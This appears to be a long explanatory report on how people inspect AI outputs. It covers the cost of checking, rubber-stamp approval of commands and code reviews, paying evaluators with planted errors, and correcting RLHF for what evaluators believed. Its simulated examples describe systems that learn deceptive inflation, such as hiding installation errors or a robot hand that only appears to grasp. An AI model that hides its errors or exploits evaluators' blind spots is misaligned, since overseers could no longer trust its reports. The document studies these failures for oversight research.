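Missing steps were also the hardest flaw for six AI models to detect, and the most common one in the reasoning those models wrote themselves. Detection depended heavily on the instructions. A model found 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when given a list of error types, and it wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

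## What does inspection cost, and how much do evaluators do?

Execution results, source documents and traces only help an evaluator who consults them, and consulting them takes time, money, expertise and attention. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it takes to grade professional work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations took 109 minutes on average to grade a deliverable, which costs $86 at typical wages. Experts estimated that doing the same task from scratch would take them 404 minutes, which would cost $361. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the expert, but an expert who reviewed its work and redid whatever fell short was only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. The graders were ranking deliverables against each other, so checking a single one may be quicker.

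Checking research is slow too. In *FactReview* (2026), master's and PhD students took 95.6 minutes to review a paper unaided and found 5.6 issues. With an evidence report that an AI system had prepared in advance, they found 9.4 issues in 24.8 minutes. The model calls for each report cost $3.20.

Automated checking is cheap in absolute terms, but producing text is far cheaper. *VEX-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of fact-checking one AI-written article at over 20 cents, while the cheapest models could write it for about 0.1 cents. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 11 minutes to check a manuscript's references, most of it spent retrieving the cited papers. *DEER* (2025) lowers the price to 95 cents per thousand claims, with 77% accuracy.

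The available records of code review mostly measure waiting and discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Extra rounds suggest extra work, but rounds can vary widely in length. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers and found that running or exploring the code ranked higher among the activities that took up their time when an AI system had written it. The reviewers ranked these activities from memory, so the results don't show how much time they spent on each.

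A wage figure can leave out the expertise that inspection requires. The shop owner can't read code, so to inspect the customer program she must learn how or pay someone who can. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' output. Tests written by the same AI system wouldn't give the owner independent evidence, because a system that wrongly sorts dates as text may also write tests that expect the wrong order.

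Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one command after another stop checking them closely.

### When inspection is worth its cost

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected cost of the best decision without it, minus the expected cost of the best decision with it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that wrongly approving an output costs 20, wrongly rejecting one costs 10, and inspection always reveals the truth. If a share $q$ of outputs are wrong, approving without looking costs $20q$ on average and rejecting without looking costs $10(1-q)$. An evaluator who doesn't inspect will choose the cheaper of the two, and inspection removes that cost entirely. Its value is therefore

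$$V = \min\big(20q,\; 10(1-q)\big)$$

| Error rate | Cost of approving unseen | Cost of rejecting unseen | Most that inspection is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 33% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 12 | 4 | 4 |

If an inspection costs 1, the evaluator should inspect when the error rate is above 5% and approve without inspecting when it is below that. Reliable systems therefore get less inspection, even from careful evaluators who want the right outcome.

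This changes what an approval means. When the evaluator inspects every output of the 10% system, her approval raises the chance that an item is correct from 90% to 100%. When she approves everything from the 1% system without inspecting, the chance stays at 99%. Her approval then reflects only the system's record, so a reward model trained on such approvals couldn't learn to tell good outputs from bad ones. (If she inspects some features and neglects others, the reward model can also misestimate how much she cares about each.) The more reliable system also delivers more errors to its users, one in a hundred instead of none, though its total cost is lower.

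Real inspections miss faults and raise false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong outputs but also flags 5% of correct ones, and the evaluator rejects whatever it flags. At a 10% error rate, rejecting wrong outputs saves $20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ and rejecting correct ones wastes $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$, so the checker is worth 1.35. At a 1% error rate, it saves 0.18 and wastes about 0.5, so the evaluator would do better to ignore it even if it were free. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly concludes that using language models to check citations is worthwhile mainly where errors are common, or where a person reviews the flagged items and clears the false alarms.

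People can also check for longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing fault within $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. If a fault costs $R$ minutes to repair now and $c$ minutes to deal with later, the best checking time is

$$t^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

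when $q$ is above $q^\dagger$, and zero otherwise. The evaluator stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, that happens once the remaining chance of a fault has fallen to about 0.85%. An evaluator should spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a system that errs 10% of the time, and less than one minute if it errs 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts contain a fault. The better system saves time without making the finished work more accurate, until its own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops.

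This assumes that the evaluator knows the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks a fairly unreliable system errs a tenth as often as it does will save about 12 minutes per task on checking, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra faults are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. Human reviewers may react differently.

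Evaluators can learn the error rate only by inspecting outputs. As with random tests of a program, they need 59 error-free results in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the switching point in the invented example. An evaluator may need to start again whenever the developer updates the system.

Some reinforcement-learning models include this trade-off. At each step, the learner chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fee to see the reward, which counts towards its total either way. Seeing the reward may not be worth the fee for that step alone, but it can still be worthwhile if it improves later choices. Similarly, an occasional inspection of the 1% system is worth only 0.2 for the item itself. But if it helped to reveal that an update had raised the error rate to 10%, the evaluator could resume inspecting and save 1 on every later item. In the simplest of these models,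 the learner always sees the true reward after paying the fee, whereas an evaluator can open the right document and still misread it.

### Who pays for the mistake

The evaluator often does the checking while somebody else bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose the shop owner pays a reviewer a fixed fee per program. Inspection costs the reviewer 1, and a wrong approval costs the owner 20 but the reviewer only 2, perhaps through occasional complaints. At a 10% error rate, inspection is worth 2 to the owner but only 0.2 to the reviewer, who will skip it because it costs more than that. Inspection would be worthwhile for the reviewer only if a wrong approval cost them at least 10, half of the owner's loss.

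Aligning these incentives may not be enough, because people buy too little information even when they benefit from it themselves. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025) describes a simulated hiring experiment in which evaluators judged whether candidates had scored above a set bar on a maths and science test. Evaluators knew what share of the men and what share of the women in the pool had scored above the bar. They could buy up to five imperfect signals about each candidate, at 5 cents per signal, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

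Evaluators bought a median of two signals, and in nearly 25% of cases they bought none. An ideal reasoner would always have bought at least three. Evaluators who chose how many to buy were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% for a group that had to view all five. Some of that gap would remain even with ideal buying, since five signals provide more information than three. Evaluators who started with more biased impressions, and so most needed the evidence, were also more likely to buy none.

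The candidates were people, not AI outputs. But an evaluator who approves a program because the system that wrote it is usually right similarly relies on a group average when evidence about the individual case is available.

### How often people look

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed or pilot AI agents in 2025 and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The survey didn't measure how closely the evaluators inspected the outputs. Other researchers have counted clicks, approvals and review comments, which are all imperfect signs of inspection.

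People rarely click through to the sources that AI search summaries cite. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that they made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. We can't infer that everyone else believed the summary, since some will have ignored it, known the answer already or clicked an ordinary search result (as happened in 8% of visits). A click also doesn't show that someone read the relevant passage. These people were searching for their own purposes, and nobody had asked them to judge the summary. When Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked people to assess claims with the documents on the same screen,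 most opened all of them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or just because a plan contains more to disagree with.

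A better test uses a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. A count of approvals also leaves out commands that run without a request, as in the quarter of interactive sessions that start with requests turned off.

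**AI-written code.** *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

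| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A written comment shows that a reviewer engaged with something in the change. An approval without one could follow an hour of testing or no reading at all, so the table doesn't measure how much inspection took place. It does show that visible signs of inspection became rarer while the load per reviewer doubled. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have singled them out for less scrutiny. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but that time includes waiting. The share of changes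 that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though developers only reverse a change after somebody notices a problem.

Results from public projects are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, and only 15.9% had a review involving a person. Those figures partly reflect which projects use agents. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones went unreviewed, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each.

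But in those reviews, about 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues count as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). On the other hand, someone may test a change on their own computer and merge it without recording a review.

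Measured review rates also depend on how researchers count. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that AI-written changes in open-source AI research projects typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

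Even a recorded human review may rely on another AI system's reading of the output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for review, most of them at least half the time. Many used it to understand the change they were reviewing. Such a reviewer's approval could be well informed, or the reviewer could have missed the same problems the AI did.

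### Paying people to look

Employers can't see annotators' effort directly, but they can mix in test items whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract for annotators who compare AI outputs. Everyone gets a base wage, and those whose answers to the test items suggest enough care also get a bonus. In one version of the model, an annotator judges carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise flips a coin.

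Suppose there are 20 test items, a careful judgement is right 95% of the time, and the bonus requires 16 correct answers. An annotator who is always careful gets the bonus 99.7% of the time, one who is careful half the time and guesses otherwise gets it 32% of the time, and one who always guesses gets it 0.6% of the time. Guessing half the time would therefore cost an annotator about two-thirds of the expected bonus.

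Liu and colleagues assume that annotators understand the contract, dislike financial risk and find each further increase in care harder than the last. They conclude that a good test item should have a highly certain answer and look like the ordinary items, so that annotators can't recognise it and save their effort for it. In experiments with online workers, such items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the traditional survey check of telling people to pick a particular answer.

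When people judge AI outputs, a test item also has to require the kind of inspection the employer wants. People can find an obvious typing error by reading the code, so to reward those who run the program, the employer would need something like the shop's date fault, along with the spreadsheet that exposes it.

Test items work less well when evaluators start from an AI system's answer. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time will pass almost any test made of ordinary items. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this defeats any payment based only on accuracy. In a simple version of their model, an evaluator who puts in effort $e$, between 0 and 1, catches an AI error with probability $e$ at a personal cost of $e^2/2$. If the system errs with probability $q$ and each correct final answer earns $w$, the evaluator's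 expected payoff is

$$w\,[1 - q(1 - e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

which is highest at $e = wq$. To get evaluators to catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay $w = 0.5/q$ per correct answer. That is 5 when the system errs 10% of the time, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. Nearly all of this money rewards evaluators for answers that the system got right by itself. More elaborate accuracy bonuses can slow the growth in pay, but Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

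Their solution is to plant errors. With probability $\rho$, the employer makes the AI system give a wrong answer to a task whose correct answer the employer knows, and pays a bonus $b$ to an evaluator who corrects it. The evaluator's payoff from effort is now $\rho b e - e^2/2$, which is highest at $e = \rho b$. This effort no longer depends on the system's own error rate. If 5% of the answers are planted errors and the bonus is 10, evaluators catch half of all errors, and the average bonus is only 0.25 per task. Yin and colleagues also study how to divide a limited budget between these audits and ordinary labelling, which is one case of the problem of combining cheap feedback with careful feedback.

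The scheme assumes that evaluators know how often errors are planted and what the bonus is, respond rationally, and choose their effort before they can tell whether an item is planted. The employer also needs a way to make the system fail. An employer without one can look for tasks the system already gets wrong, but adding many of those makes the work unrepresentative. Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted error, but Anthropic used it to measure attention, not to pay for it.

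The planted errors also need to resemble natural ones. If they're easier to spot, evaluators can earn every bonus by skimming and still miss the faults that matter. To plant realistic errors, the employer needs to know what the system's natural errors look like, which requires someone to have inspected its work closely.

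## Can a learner correct for what the evaluator did not see?

Paying evaluators to inspect more closely improves their verdicts. Developers could also keep their existing verdicts and interpret them differently. If the developers of the robot hand had known that evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have credited the approval to grasping instead of hovering, and the hand would have learned the right goal despite the mistaken verdict.

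Lang and colleagues worked out when a learner can correct for what the evaluator did not see. Lang and Forré later extended the idea to evaluators with simpler and more realistic beliefs.

### Putting beliefs into the formula

The correction arranges the evaluator's beliefs $B(s \mid o)$ in a table, the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each observation $o$ and a column for each sequence of states $s$. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by the list of true returns $G$ gives the same averages as $G_{\text{obs}}$, which determine the evaluator's choices:

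$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s), \qquad P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')]}}$$

Ordinary RLHF treats these averages as the value of the behaviour itself. A corrected learner searches for the returns $G$ that, once averaged using the evaluator's beliefs, make the recorded choices most probable. It can use the same fitting method as before, but it also needs $\mathbf{B}$, $\beta$ and a record of what each evaluator observed. A program that generates the log evaluators see can pass the same log to the learner. If evaluators choose which files to open, someone has to record which ones they opened.

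The learner can sometimes recover the returns without a record of what the evaluator saw, though this is harder when observations omit information than when they are only noisy. Lang and colleagues show that, in the noisy case, enough data can reveal the returns without this record if the noise is mathematically reversible and the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that rules nothing out.

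### What feedback cannot settle

Suppose an AI system can tidy the shop's customer list in two ways. Method A makes a backup first and method B doesn't, but both end with the message "list tidied". The owner sees only the message and thinks the two methods are equally likely. The system can also leave the list alone, which she would notice and which is worth 0 to her.

With $\beta = 0.2$, she prefers the message to an untouched list 73% of the time. The learner can work back from that figure to a value of 5 for the message. Since her beliefs give each method a weight of one half, the learner knows that

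$$\tfrac{1}{2}G(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}G(B) = 5$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and they recommend different behaviour.

| Value of A (backup) | Value of B (no backup) | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Use either method |
| 10 | 0 | Make a backup |
| 0 | 10 | Skip the backup |

More comparisons would make the estimate of 5 more precise, but they would not show which row is correct. Values of 1,000 and −990 fit the comparisons just as well, so there is no limit to how much the system could lose by acting on the wrong pair. This ambiguity remains even though the learner has an exact model of the owner's beliefs.

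Theorem 5.2 by Lang and colleagues describes every solution that fits the feedback. A return function $\tilde{G}$ fits if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ is harmless because it raises every behaviour's value equally. The kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every adjustment that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, such as adding 5 to method A and subtracting 5 from method B. $\Gamma$ adds up the rewards of individual states to give a return, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every return function that can arise in this way. Lang and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the set of all adjustments that meet both conditions and so go undetected. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to the constant, and therefore the best policy.

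The requirement that returns be sums of state rewards can remove an ambiguity that seems unavoidable. In the earlier NumPy example, skipping the installation and quietly succeeding leave the same log. The learner can nevertheless separate their values by using other logs:

1. If the system tries to install NumPy before Python, the attempt visibly fails. Comparing this log with one where the system did nothing shows that a failure costs 1.
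2. If the system installs Python and NumPy then fails, the log shows both events. Adding back the cost of the failure gives the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy.
3. The silent log is worth an average of skipping and quiet success, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. The learner now knows the value of skipping, so it can solve for quiet success.

A trusting evaluator who gives quiet success a 90% chance values the silent log at 4.5 above skipping. A suspicious evaluator who gives it a 10% chance values the same log at 0.5 above skipping. If the learner divides each value by that evaluator's probability of quiet success, it gets the correct value in both cases, since $4.5/0.9 = 0.5/0.1 = 5$.

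The CUDA example has no such detour. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system used the command that hides errors. The evaluator values the two successes equally, but the learner can recover only their average. The learner could therefore assign a very high value to success with error-hiding switched on, offset it with a low value for ordinary success, and still match every verdict, and a system trained on those values would hide its errors.

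### The correction in four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four settings of these two examples in which ordinary RLHF had failed.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected for beliefs | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time, evaluator gives a hidden failure 50% | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | No |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time, evaluator gives a hidden failure 90% | Install, log errors | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
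| NumPy, trusting evaluator | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Yes |
| NumPy, suspicious evaluator | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Yes |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. Ambiguity explains the failure in the first row, where the system still showed deceptive inflation. The theory also predicts ambiguity in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correction's success there to luck. Ten training runs all produced the same policy, so the luck probably came from how the training procedure settled on one of many solutions.

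In the last row, the evaluator still undervalued the quiet installation by 2.25 on average, but the system chose it because the learner had corrected for the evaluator's suspicion.

The test conditions were favourable because the learner received the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs and exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences. The test therefore supports the theory but provides little evidence about human evaluators, whose beliefs a developer would have to estimate.

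Knowing the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. When several return functions fit, the learner needs a further principle for choosing among them, and Lang and colleagues leave open what it should be. It might be one that makes the system act cautiously when the value of an action is uncertain.

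### When the beliefs are slightly wrong

Suppose the learner uses $\mathbf{B} + \Delta$ instead of the true matrix, where the size of the error $\Delta$ is at most $\rho$. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity under the true matrix and $\rho$ is small enough, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,XY(12XY^2 + 1)$$

$Y$ measures how strongly $\mathbf{B}$ can magnify a return function. $X$ is large when very different return functions would lead to nearly the same feedback. (Formally, with $\mathbf{B}$ restricted to possible return functions, $Y = \|\mathbf{B}\|$ and $X = \|(\mathbf{B}^T\mathbf{B})^{-1}\|$.) The same bound applies to the estimated value of every policy, so a sufficiently small mistake about beliefs can only slightly reduce the value of the policy the system chooses. The theorem gives no bound when ambiguity remains,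 as in the CUDA example.

The NumPy example shows why $X$ matters. If the trusting evaluator gives quiet success a 90% chance and the learner assumes 80%, the learner infers that quiet success is worth $4.5/0.8$, or about 5.6, instead of 5. The quiet installation still comes out best. If the suspicious evaluator gives quiet success a 10% chance and the learner assumes 20%, the inferred value is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. A quiet installation that works half the time then seems worth 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one, and the system goes back to producing needless logs. The learner's estimate is off by ten percentage points in both cases, but the error matters more with the suspicious evaluator because their verdict on the silent log depends so little on the value of quiet success.

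### Beliefs about features

No developer could write out an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that an evaluator cares about, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Each feature $\omega$ has a true strength $\lambda_\omega(s)$ in the system's behaviour, a strength $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ that the evaluator believes it has, and a reward $R_\omega$ that expresses how much the evaluator likes it. The true return and the evaluator's rating are then

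$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The same rewards $R$ appear in both equations, so the learner can use the ratings and the believed features to find $R$, then apply it to the true features. Lang and Forré mostly assume that evaluators can give numerical ratings, and treat comparisons separately.

One of their examples involves security holes. With invented values, suppose a valid program is worth 4 and a hole subtracts 10.

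| Program | What the evaluator believes | Rating | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no hole | Valid, no hole | 4 | 4 |
| Valid, obvious hole | Valid, with a hole | −6 | −6 |
| Valid, hidden hole | Valid, no hole | 4 | −6 |

From the first two ratings, the learner can infer that a hole lowers a program's rating by 10, and it can subtract 10 from the third program's rating even though the evaluator approved that program. A learner that attributed every rating to the programs' true features would average the two insecure programs' ratings, −6 and 4, to get −1 and conclude that a hole lowers the rating by only 5.

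The correction depends on the evaluator having noticed one hole. If they had missed every hole, their ratings would not show how much they mind holes, and a learner could give holes a positive reward without contradicting the feedback. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains. By their Theorem 2.11, a model is complete whenever the true features of every possible behaviour equal some weighted sum of the feature profiles that the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore misjudge many outputs, but they have to recognise each kind of fault at least some of the time.

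The learner also has to know that the third program has a hole, because the correction supplies only the evaluator's dislike of holes, not a way to find them. A developer who can reliably find holes could report them to the evaluator, so the correction is most useful when asking again would be expensive or the evaluator wouldn't understand the report.

### Models that cover the evaluator's beliefs

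Developers rarely know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a substitute model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that for any rewards the true model allows, the substitute has rewards that produce the same returns and the same feedback. The substitute may draw distinctions that the evaluator never makes, which can add ambiguity but never reduce it. If the substitute is still complete, any rewards that reproduce the feedback in it also give the true returns.

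The main example is a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand earns a reward of 1 each time it presses while in the button's cell. The evaluator watches from below, so they can tell which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. They also see every press. Rotated or reflected versions of a scene count as the same, so there are only three arrangements, with the hand and button in the same cell, in neighbouring cells or in diagonally opposite cells.

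The developers' model lists all 16 combinations of hand and button positions. It assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have equal rewards and that only pressing the button can earn a reward. This model covers the evaluator's and has no ambiguity. One of the evaluator's views of a press is possible only when the hand and button are diagonally opposite, which fixes the reward for that arrangement. A second view then fixes the reward for when they are in neighbouring cells, and a third fixes it for when they are in the same cell.

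Without the symmetry assumption, the model still covers the evaluator's but is no longer complete. The learner could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in its upside-down mirror image. The two scenes look the same from below and the evaluator thinks them equally likely, so the changes cancel out in every rating. A developer who correctly assumes that orientation doesn't matter therefore gains information that no amount of feedback would provide.

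### Borrowing the features from a large model

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, in place of the evaluator's features. Activations are the numbers the model computes while reading. Developers would first give the model what the evaluator saw and train a linear function, called a probe, to predict the evaluator's rating from the activations. They would then give the model a full record of the system's behaviour and use the same probe to score that behaviour.

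The substitute covers the evaluator's beliefs if a linear function can translate the activations into the features the person has in mind. Sparse autoencoders, tools that extract interpretable features from a model's activations, provide some evidence that this is possible. The translation also has to work for the evaluator's mistakes. If a person would overlook a security hole, the activations used to predict their rating shouldn't register it either. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and suggest three ways to approach it:

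- If the evaluator lacks information but not skill, the developers can use the same model and give it only what the evaluator saw.
- If the evaluator also lacks skill, the developers can prompt or train the model to think like a typical evaluator. But a model can imitate a person's answers while its activations still register what the person would miss.
- The developers can use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which may have some of the same blind spots as a person. Nothing guarantees that it would have the right ones.

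The method for missing information is close to ordinary RLHF. The main change is that the reward model gets only what the evaluator saw while it learns from their ratings, but gets everything when it scores the system. For the shop's customer program, if the evaluators only read code, the reward model would get only the code while it learned from their verdicts. When scoring, it would also get the result of a run, and would have to recognise a discarded December record as the kind of fault that people had objected to when they could see it in the code. Training the system on those scores would also change which programs the reward model encounters, which could expose errors that were rare before.

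Lang and Forré's paper is entirely theoretical. To test their method, they propose starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers know, then comparing it with ordinary RLHF while varying how much the evaluators can see. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a related problem. It derives limits on the error in a learned reward when beliefs about hidden states are inexact, but an algorithm computes those beliefs from a model of the environment. They are not the beliefs of the people who gave the feedback.

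### Finding out what evaluators believed

A learner can't tell from a verdict alone what the evaluator believed. Someone who approves the hovering hand may want it to hold the ball and think it is doing so, or may see that it is hovering and like that. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner can't infer both what people value and how they make choices without further assumptions. Existing data provides little help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses, the preferred response and often a timestamp.

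*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) describes a similar gap in benchmarks with several annotators per question, which don't record the beliefs behind individual choices. The paper introduces an artificial benchmark where those beliefs are known. But a "belief" in this benchmark is a rule for picking an object in a picture, not a view of what happened out of sight.

Developers could ask a sample of evaluators what they think the system did before asking for a verdict. This would have quickly exposed the robot hand's trick. But it would take time, and the question might make those evaluators look more carefully than usual, so their answers could misrepresent what the other evaluators believe.

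Beliefs also differ from person to person, and using the average belief works for numerical ratings but not for comparisons. Suppose half the evaluators in the NumPy example are trusting (90%) and half suspicious (10%), so the average belief in quiet success is 50%. If they give numerical ratings, the silent log averages 2.5, and $2.5/0.5$ correctly gives 5. If they make comparisons with $\beta = 1$, the logistic formula distorts the average. Their pooled choices imply that a quiet success is worth about 6.5 when the silent log is compared with a verbose success, but about 2.5 when it is compared with a visible failure. The learner would need to know which evaluators were suspicious, or at least how suspicion varies among them. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a single evaluator with fixed values.

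Beliefs can change even when the evaluators stay the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which shaping people's expectations in advance changed both their beliefs about an AI agent's abilities and which behaviour they preferred. The study concerned beliefs about what the agent could do rather than what it had done, but evaluators use their beliefs about an agent's abilities to guess what it did.

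Training can cause such a change by itself. Suppose the correction works with the suspicious evaluator, and the system learns to install NumPy quietly. As the evaluator discovers this, their belief that a silent log means success gradually rises from 10% to 90%, and they now value the silent log at 4.5. A learner that still assumes 10% infers that a quiet success is worth $4.5/0.1 = 45$, nine times its true value. An installation then seems worth attempting with only a 3% chance of working, although the true threshold is about 17%. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep measuring the evaluator's beliefs as the system changed.

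## Can a learner tell a close call from a missed difference?

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of the shop's customer program and split 50–50. The versions may be equally good, or one may have the date fault and nobody noticed, so people picked more or less at random. The owner could safely use either version in the first case but not in the second.

A standard reward model treats a close call and a missed difference alike. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only a difference in value can move the chance of a vote away from 50%, so an even split implies equal value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls a comparison "hard because close" if the outputs really are similar in value, and "hard because hidden" if a large difference is difficult to notice. Xing argues that comparisons involving subtle misbehaviour by AI systems are mostly hard because hidden.

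### Attention as a multiplier

Xing starts from rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the evidence $\omega$ settles on a way of choosing that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a)$$

Here $u$ is the payoff from choosing output $a$, and $\kappa$ is the cost of a unit of information. The mutual information $I$ measures how closely the choice depends on the evidence. Someone who always picks the left-hand output has an information cost of zero, because their choice doesn't depend on the evidence.

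From this, Xing derives the log odds of choosing output 1 over output 0 for a given state of the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid \omega)}{P(0 \mid \omega)} = \alpha + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big[u(1,\omega) - u(0,\omega)\big]$$

The term $\alpha$ is the evaluator's overall tendency to pick one output over the other. The difference in payoff affects the choice more when information is easier to get.

For recorded votes, Xing uses a formula that looks almost the same:

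$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

The log odds are $\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a default tendency, $\beta$ is attention, and $\Delta$ is the difference in value according to an informed judgement. The default can include a preference for familiar formats or for whichever output comes first.

This second formula is an assumption. The derivation covers choices in one state of the evidence, not the overall share of votes across many states. It also ties the default to the evaluator's expectations and the cost of information, whereas the second formula lets the default take any value. Xing identifies one case where the second formula holds exactly: the facts about the two outputs are already fixed, the evaluator doesn't know them in advance, and either choice remains possible.

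When there is no default, a program that is better by 3 gets 95% of the votes at an attention of 1, 57% at 0.1 and 50% at 0. Ordinary reward models often include a $\beta$ too, but they use the same value for every comparison, which only rescales the scores. Xing lets attention differ between comparisons, which can change the ranking.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Suppose programs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are the same short program, except that C has one extra, obvious fault. A is correct but long and organised differently, so comparing it with either of the others takes more work than most evaluators put in. The programs are invented, but the numbers follow an example of Xing's.

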